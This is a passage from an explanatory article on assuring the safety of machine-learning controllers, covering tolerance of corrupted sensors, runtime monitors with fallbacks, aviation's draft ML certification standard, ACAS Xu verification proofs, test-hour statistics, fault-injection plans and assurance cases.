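Two-out-of-three voting is the case with q = 1. Comparing two sensors, such as the two vanes on the 737 MAX, can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong, and it detects nothing if both report the same false value. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) notes that, in general, correct recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are under attack.

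When sensors measure different quantities, the number of sensors can be a misleading guide to how many corrupted ones a system can correct. For example, a car with two position sensors and two speed sensors can't correct even one corrupted sensor, because removing both position sensors leaves only the speed, which doesn't determine where the car is. Adding more speed sensors wouldn't help. Three position sensors alone would be enough to correct one corrupted sensor, because software can calculate the speed from successive positions.

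The count q must also include every channel that one event can corrupt. A spoofer can mislead all five satellite receivers on a drone with the same signal. For that attack, q is 5, which is more than the two corrupted receivers that a set of five seems to tolerate, so the extra receivers don't protect against it.

Fawzi and colleagues also show that stabilising a linear system despite corrupted sensors is in some sense equivalent to recovering its state. This suggests that feeding all the readings directly into a more sophisticated controller doesn't avoid the limit. Their result assumes that the attacker controls the same channels throughout and that the designers know exactly how the system behaves.

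### What a monitor in a mobile-phone network needs to measure

A monitor doesn't always need the complete state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies the 2q condition to runtime assurance for learned controllers that balance traffic between mobile-phone cells. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from a linear model of six cells in a ring, not from a working network.

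In the model, the learned controller shifts load between cells, and the monitor hands control to a fallback when a cell gets close to overload. Six measurement channels carry data from handsets, which an attacker may own, and two carry data from counters inside the base stations. With these eight channels, the monitor can tolerate one corrupted channel if it has to protect every cell.

Al-Eryani proves that the monitor only needs to recover the quantity that determines safety. Two states that the monitor can't distinguish cause no problem if they are equally safe. For example, moving load from one cell to another leaves the total load unchanged, so a monitor that limits only the total doesn't need to detect the move.

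| What the monitor protects | Corrupted channels it can tolerate |
|---|---|
| All six cells | 1 |
| One cell | 2 |
| Two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| Three cells, adjacent or alternating | 1 |
| Total load | 3 |

The gain depends on the layout of the network. Protecting only the total load raised the tolerable number in 78% of 32 simulated layouts, but in none where the cells formed a one-way chain. The total can also be acceptable while one cell is overloaded, so this condition is appropriate only if the harm comes from the total.

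The equivalence holds exactly only for noise-free measurements. Small errors in the model can also make a system seem safer than it is. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from recorded data, with an error of about 0.14%, the standard calculation gave a tolerance of three corrupted channels instead of the correct one. The extra tolerance relied on differences between readings that were far too small to measure in practice. Al-Eryani therefore recommends that engineers who publish a tolerance also state the smallest difference they count as measurable.

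### Where to put trusted sensors

The 2q condition allows for corruption in any channel. If designers have good reason to trust some channels, the requirement becomes weaker. Al-Eryani compared the two assumptions for different numbers of base-station counters:

| Trusted counters | Tolerable number if any channel may be corrupt | Tolerable number if only handset channels may be corrupt |
|---|---|---|
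| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, trusting them raises the number of corrupted channels the monitor can tolerate from two to six, which is every handset channel in the model. Three counters determine the state on their own, so the monitor can ignore all the handset data. Trusting the counters makes no difference when there are only two, because two can't determine the state alone.

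By the same principle, the motion and wheel sensors that served as a backup against lidar spoofing aren't enough for a car's monitor, because they can't track the car's position in its lane for long. The monitor also needs a trusted source of position.

Where sensors are placed can matter as much as how many there are. On the six-cell ring, two neighbouring counters could tolerate two corrupted channels, while two counters placed as far apart as possible could tolerate only one. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this result, so engineers have to calculate which differences between states each sensor can reveal instead of just spreading the sensors out.

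A trusted reading needs accurate content as well as a verified origin, so authentication alone isn't enough. Comparing messages from several learned controllers isn't enough either. In one of Al-Eryani's tests, an attacker corrupted the data underlying all the controllers' reports, so the reports stayed consistent with each other while the load went far beyond its limit.

An attacker can also use real phones to create real traffic. The monitor measures this traffic correctly, but the network can still become unsafe if the fallback is too weak. In simulation, the fallback kept the network safe with up to 2 extra sessions per time step, but not with 5.

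### Switching when the state is uncertain

If the readings fit both a safe and an unsafe state, the monitor can still protect the system by treating the situation as unsafe. Al-Eryani's preferred monitor checks every state that fits the readings, given the assumed number of corrupted channels, and switches to the fallback if any of them is too close to the limit. Without noise, it never leaves the learned controller in charge when the state is unsafe, as long as the fallback works and the attacker controls no more channels than the designers assumed.

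The table shows how several monitors responded to the same simulated attack:

| Monitor's rule | Switches to fallback | Largest load deviation, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept one state that fits, in the worst case the attacker's choice | never | 52.9 |
| Use a simple best fit to all readings | step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switch if any state that fits is too close to the limit | step 13 | 0.58 |
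| Switch as soon as the readings are ambiguous | step 5 | 0.23 |

The simple best fit also kept the system safe here, but it underestimated the load and has no general guarantee. Switching at the first ambiguity left the largest margin, but it interrupted the learned controller eight steps earlier than Al-Eryani's preferred monitor did.

Even under the cautious rules, an attacker can force the system into its fallback. For a car on an empty road, that may mean an unnecessary stop. For an insulin pump whose fallback is to stop, hours of uncertain readings are as dangerous as a sensor that reads falsely low. Such a system needs a fallback that is safe for as long as the attack may last, or an independent measurement that resolves the uncertainty.

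## Aviation's planned standard for machine learning and the evidence it asks for

A monitor and fallback protect a system only if the designers' assumptions are right, for example about how many sensors can fail at once. Before new equipment flies on a civil aircraft, an aviation authority has to accept the evidence for these assumptions. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and EASA in the European Union. Both usually rely on standards written by industry committees. A joint committee is still drafting the standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983.

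### Why engineers can't trace a requirement to a weight

Software on airliners normally follows DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). Developers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test every requirement. Engineers also examine invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

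In hand-written code, the requirement "do not trim the nose down if the two vanes differ by more than 5°" is a single comparison. A reviewer can find the line, and a tester can feed in vane readings of 5° and 26° and check that the trim does not move. A neural network's code multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum, and these few lines are the same whatever the network has learned. The network's response to vanes that disagree depends on thousands of weights together, and no single weight implements the requirement.

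Engineers also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have run. In conventional software, low coverage reveals untested branches, such as the one that handles a missing reading. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that a single test can give a neural network 100% coverage, because every input passes through every neuron. Testing every combination of active neurons instead is impractical. In a network with 300 ReLU units, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

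### What the draft standard covers

The engineering standards body SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, set up their joint committee in 2019. The committee first reviewed the existing standards, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that conventional methods were not enough on their own.

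A presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft. It covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic control systems, but its first issue has three important limits:

- The model must learn from examples with known answers and stay fixed once in use. Reinforcement learning has to wait for the second issue, so the learned drone-separation policies fall outside the first.
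- Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The first issue stops at level C.
- Information security is out of scope, and with it most of the problem of forged satellite signals and altered readings. A subgroup is preparing a separate report on security.

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) outlines the development steps. For a taxiing network like TaxiNet, they might look like this:

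1. The developers define the system's operational design domain, such as taxiing at up to 5 m/s on dry runways in daylight.
2. They translate it into a domain for the *machine-learning constituent*, which is the model together with the data processing it needs. This domain might specify ranges of offset, heading and image brightness, and the colours of the painted lines.
3. They assemble data that cover this second domain, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
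4. They train the model and verify it against its requirements.
5. They write an exact description of the trained model, build it into the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as it did in training.

In the second step, developers can easily overlook a condition. A developer who specifies "daylight", for example, may not consider the aircraft's own shadow, which caused many of TaxiNet's afternoon failures. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds the same difficulty in EASA's framework, which gives only limited guidance on turning operational assumptions into evidence about a network.

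The committee takes a performance-based approach to robustness, so a model must meet agreed thresholds with an accepted amount of error. How developers measure that error matters, because two networks with the same error rate can pose different risks. Suppose one network misreads 1% of images, scattered along the runway, and another misreads every image on the last 1% of the runway. An aircraft using the first network corrects each mistake with the next image, while one using the second may leave the runway.

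Public descriptions of the draft give much less detail on monitoring and abnormal inputs than on development. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention monitoring in operation and logging of behaviour as areas where the rest of the aircraft has to allow for a model's uncertainty. SAE International and EUROCAE classify sensors and data links as "random hardware", the conventional category for parts that fail by chance at a measurable rate. This category fits a camera that goes dead, which existing safety analysis already covers. It fits less well when a vane leaves the workshop with a constant bias, and it doesn't cover fog, because the camera has not failed.

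### A moving publication date

ED-324/ARP6983 is not yet in force. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a public version. An earlier version of EUROCAE's working group page gave the end of 2025, and the presentation to the FAA in August 2025 gave June 2026. By the time of that presentation, a first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE had invited comments from outsiders in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The latest version of the page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Use cases, other supporting material and a report on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

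According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also wants the draft to ask for more evidence about the finished model and less about the process that produced it. The FAA's list includes the expected error, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid input values. It also includes "unintended behavior", which the FAA defines as the output for an input outside the operational design domain. The objection is reasonable, because a team can document every step correctly and still produce a network that follows a painted strip off the runway.

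Until the standard exists, manufacturers have to agree on the evidence with regulators case by case. Collins Aerospace did so with the FAA for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a slower algorithm. They chose a level D function because the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm.

### EASA's proposals

EASA is writing binding rules and technical guidance at the same time. Its first proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its replies, and that a second proposal would apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

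EASA told the trade magazine Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. The proposal also addresses how a system behaves when it receives data from outside its intended domain.

The guidance takes the form of a concept paper. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and took comments until 12 August. Under the earlier issues, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, applicants test the model on independent data, examine small disturbances and unusual situations, and give a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. The simplest such bound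 uses n independent test images. With 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 images the last term is 1.2 percentage points, so a network that gets 2% of them wrong has a true error rate of at most 3.2%. But the formula holds only for new images from the same mix of conditions, so the bound doesn't apply after a distribution shift, however many images the developers test.

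EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants in early talks whether their validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", and how they will detect changing data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. These questions cover most of the failures in the earlier sections, but they have no pass criteria.

### The road-vehicle documents and AMLAS

Carmakers have several published documents to work from. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, an older standard on faults, to AI components. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS (2021), from the University of York, is a six-stage method for building such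 a case for a machine-learning component, from its safety requirements to its deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the aviation committee drew on UL 4600 and AMLAS.

The table compares the evidence each one requires that a system can handle bad inputs.

| Document | Missing or late | False | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | leaves faults to ISO 26262 | tests of known sensor weaknesses; leaves attacks to a security standard | a search for unknown dangerous scenarios and an estimate of the remaining risk |
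| ISO/PAS 8800 | analysis of faults that affect the AI component | analysis of errors in the component's output | an argument that the data cover the intended inputs, and measures during operation |
| UL 4600 | argument and evidence for each relevant sensor fault | the same, with a security plan | an argument that the vehicle handles departures from its domain |
| AMLAS | robustness tests, if the developers identified the hazard | the same | checks in operation that the assumptions still hold, and a response if they don't |
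| ED-324/ARP6983, draft | conventional analysis of sensors and links | the same for random errors; attacks out of scope | a defined domain and representative data |

None of them sets a general pass mark, such as surviving a two-second dropout at a given speed. The manufacturer chooses the criterion and has to justify it. This is sensible because a two-second gap in readings is negligible for an insulin pump, but a car on a motorway travels 60 m in that time. However, the result then depends on whether the developers thought of the fault, and Boeing's engineers had not foreseen how pilots would respond to repeated MCAS activations.

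### What the collision-avoidance proofs cover

The strongest evidence about a network is a mathematical proof. The best-known example is for ACAS Xu, a system that directs a drone to turn left, turn right or carry on when another aircraft comes near. An early version stored its logic in a table of about 2 GB. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, each with 300 ReLU units. Every network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

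In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks. One is that the 42 networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, 457 to 549 m away, and flying directly towards the drone, with both aircraft moving at more than 290 m/s. The proof covers every reading in that range, which testing could not do.

A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input in the range produces the forbidden advice. The Reluplex program avoids the impossible task of trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations by leaving units undecided for as long as it can and splitting a case in two only when the calculation requires it. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property is proved. Reluplex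 also found inputs that violated some other properties.

These results concern one piece of advice at a time. In the example, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, so a correct warning helps only if the earlier advice was right too. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) analyses whole encounters. It proves that networks modelled on the ACAS X family avoid collisions if the aircraft's movements stay within set limits. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

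Bak and Tran then analysed the original ACAS Xu networks in the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They found encounters that end in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate and ideal turns, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. The networks were early prototypes, so the finding doesn't apply to later versions of the system. But the prototypes had been a standard test case for verification tools for five years, and most of that work had examined single outputs.

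A proof about the network's advice also holds only for sensor errors up to a chosen size. Suppose engineers prove that the advice stays correct if the reported distance is wrong by up to 30 m. For an intruder 500 m away, the proof covers readings from 470 to 530 m. A spoofer who shifts the drone's estimate of its own position by 600 m can make the intruder appear 1,100 m away, which the proof doesn't cover. Proving that the network gives the right advice for an intruder at 1,100 m would not help, because the real intruder is still 500 m away.

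Safety proofs are most useful for small random errors in reported position. To be proven safe for errors of 600 m in any direction, the network would have to keep the drone more than 600 m from every reported aircraft at all times, because the intruder could be on either side and no single turn is correct for both. Handling a large false position therefore requires a second source of position.

### How many hours of testing are enough

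Suppose a system fails at random, on average p times an hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without a failure is about e^(−pn). To support a claim that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 3.0 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The targets below are the usual ones for large aircraft.

| Worst result of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying non-stop |
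|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

One failure during the test raises the amount of testing required from 3.0/p to about 4.7/p. Changing the network restarts the count, unless the engineers can show that the change doesn't matter. The table helps explain why the draft standard stops at level C, the strictest level at which testing alone is remotely practical.

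The result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If 1% of the 300,000 hours were foggy, the system has 3,000 failure-free hours in fog, which support a failure rate in fog of less than one in 1,000 hours. An operator who flies in fog 10% of the time could then have up to one fog-related failure in 10,000 hours, ten times the target, without contradicting the test results. If nobody spoofed the satellite signals during the test, the test provides no evidence about spoofing.

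### A fault-injection plan

Testers can cause rare faults deliberately instead of waiting for them, a method called *fault injection*. If the system survives 300 injected faults of one kind without a failure, its chance of failing per fault is below 1% by the rule of three. If records show that this fault occurs once in 1,000 flight hours, the failure rate from this fault is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The 300 runs then provide as much evidence about the fault as 300,000 flight hours would, provided the injected faults resemble real ones.

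A plan for the taxiing aircraft's camera could look like this:

| Failure | What the testers do | What they vary | The aircraft passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | cut the video | length of the gap, from one frame to a minute | it brakes once the last image is 0.5 s old |
| Late images | delay the frames, or repeat an old frame with new time stamps | delay, jitter, computer load | it brakes at the same limit, and a stuck-image check triggers |
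| Corrupted images | turn the camera, dirty the lens, add glare | size of the fault and how fast it grows | it steers correctly, or stops on the runway |
| Wiring fault | swap two cameras, or mirror the image | before and during taxiing | it stays parked, or stops |
| Forged scene | paint or project a false line | position, angle, brightness | it stays on the runway |
| Replaced images | play a recording into the link | same runway or another one | it rejects the recording and brakes |
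| Unfamiliar images | use snow, yellow lines, new airports | single conditions, then pairs | it steers correctly, or stops on the runway |
| Common cause | cut the power to the camera and monitor together | moment of the cut | the brakes still work |

The timing of each fault matters as much as its type. A half-second gap in the input is harmless while the aircraft rolls along the centreline, so testers should also inject it during a turn near the edge. They need a separate instrument to measure the true position, because an aircraft with a misaligned camera appears centred in its own records. They must also check that the injected fault reached the controller as intended. In the *Alpha* tests of robot arms, for example, three different delay settings all produced the same half-second lag.

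The 1% figure doesn't apply to the forged and replaced images. An attacker looks for the worst line in the worst place, so testers have to search for it too, as in the attacks on safety-trained robots. A search that finds no such line is weaker evidence than 300 successful random runs, because a better attacker may still find one. Testing combinations of failures is also a problem, because eight kinds of failure form 28 pairs, and 300 runs of each pair make 8,400 runs, which is practical only in a simulator.

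### An assurance case for one camera

Developers turn the tests and proofs into an assurance case by connecting them to a claim. For the taxiing aircraft, the claim might be that, within its operational design domain, it stays on the runway when camera images are missing, late, false or unfamiliar. The argument needs five steps.

| Step | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code detects missing and late images within 0.5 s. | code review, fault injection | a frozen image with fresh time stamps |
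| 2. A monitor detects images that the network misreads badly. | alarm threshold set from recorded failures, tests at other airports | failures that nobody has recorded |
| 3. The aircraft can always stop on the runway. | braking tests, limits on speed and heading | a wet surface, worn brakes |
| 4. No single event disables both the camera and the braking. | analysis of power, wiring and computers | a shared part that the analysis missed |
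| 5. The operator uses the aircraft only within its domain. | procedures, records | conditions that change during taxiing |

Engineers can check the first and third steps with one calculation. At 5 m/s the aircraft rolls 2.5 m in half a second. If it then needs 15 m to brake, it travels 17.5 m in total. If it points up to 9° away from the runway's direction, it drifts up to 2.7 m sideways over that distance. An aircraft that started 3 m off the centreline would therefore stop at most 5.7 m off it, well inside a runway edge 10 m from the centreline. The calculation leaves out any turn in progress when the images stop, so the fault-injection runs have to cover that case.

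The second step is the weakest, because an alarm set from recorded failures may miss a new kind of failure, such as a sharp, well-lit image of a painted strip like the one that misled TaxiNet. The other four steps don't make up for such a miss, because the image is fresh, the brakes work and the aircraft is inside its domain.

A second source of position would strengthen the argument more than further tests of the same monitor. The aircraft could detect that it was following a line at the side of the runway by comparing a satellite position accurate to a metre or two with a runway map. The argument would then need a sixth step about spoofing of the satellite signal, which the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 does not cover.

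### Certify the network, or only the monitor and fallback?

If runtime assurance works, engineers could leave the network out of certification and apply DO-178C only to the monitor and fallback. A rule that compares two distances takes a few lines of code, and each requirement can be traced to one of those lines. Developers could also retrain the network every month without repeating the whole approval.

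A monitor saves test time only if engineers can provoke the network's dangerous errors artificially, and the provoked errors have to resemble the ones the network makes in service. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, the network makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours, and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the pair meets the target. To support the monitor's figure with the rule of three, the engineers need 3,000 dangerous errors without a miss. At one error per 100 hours, waiting for them to occur naturally takes 300,000 hours, as long as testing the complete system.

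Published monitors for camera images also have miss rates far above one in 1,000. In the landing experiment, three monitors together rejected only about half of the network's wrong answers. No simple rule checks whether a box around a runway is in the right place, and a second network that did so would itself need certification.

Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a network does not get a lower assurance level just because it is one part of a larger system. The FAA did not allow Collins a lower level on those grounds for its altitude network either.

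The case for certifying the network is strongest where the fallback is poor. An aircraft that breaks off a landing can try again only while it has fuel, so the network has to be right most of the time. A network that errs less often also triggers the fallback less often, which matters because every emergency stop has its own risks. But the available evidence is limited to proofs that hold for small errors and tests under familiar conditions, and neither covers the inputs an attacker would choose.

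Damour and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their design uses the network only in regions where verification has shown that its advice is acceptable, and uses the original table elsewhere. This works because the ACAS Xu network can be checked against the table. The insulin network can similarly be checked against the written algorithm it imitates, but a network that finds a runway in an image has no such reference.

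Certifying the monitor and fallback is therefore better when ordinary code can use a trustworthy reading to check for the danger and the fallback stays safe for as long as the problem may last. A taxiing aircraft with an independent position reading could meet both conditions, because it can stop and wait. A certified monitor can't replace evidence about the network when the network is the only source of the quantity the monitor must check, as in a camera-only car or a camera-guided landing. Until that evidence improves, the most defensible policy for such systems is to keep the permitted risk low, as both EASA and the draft standard do.
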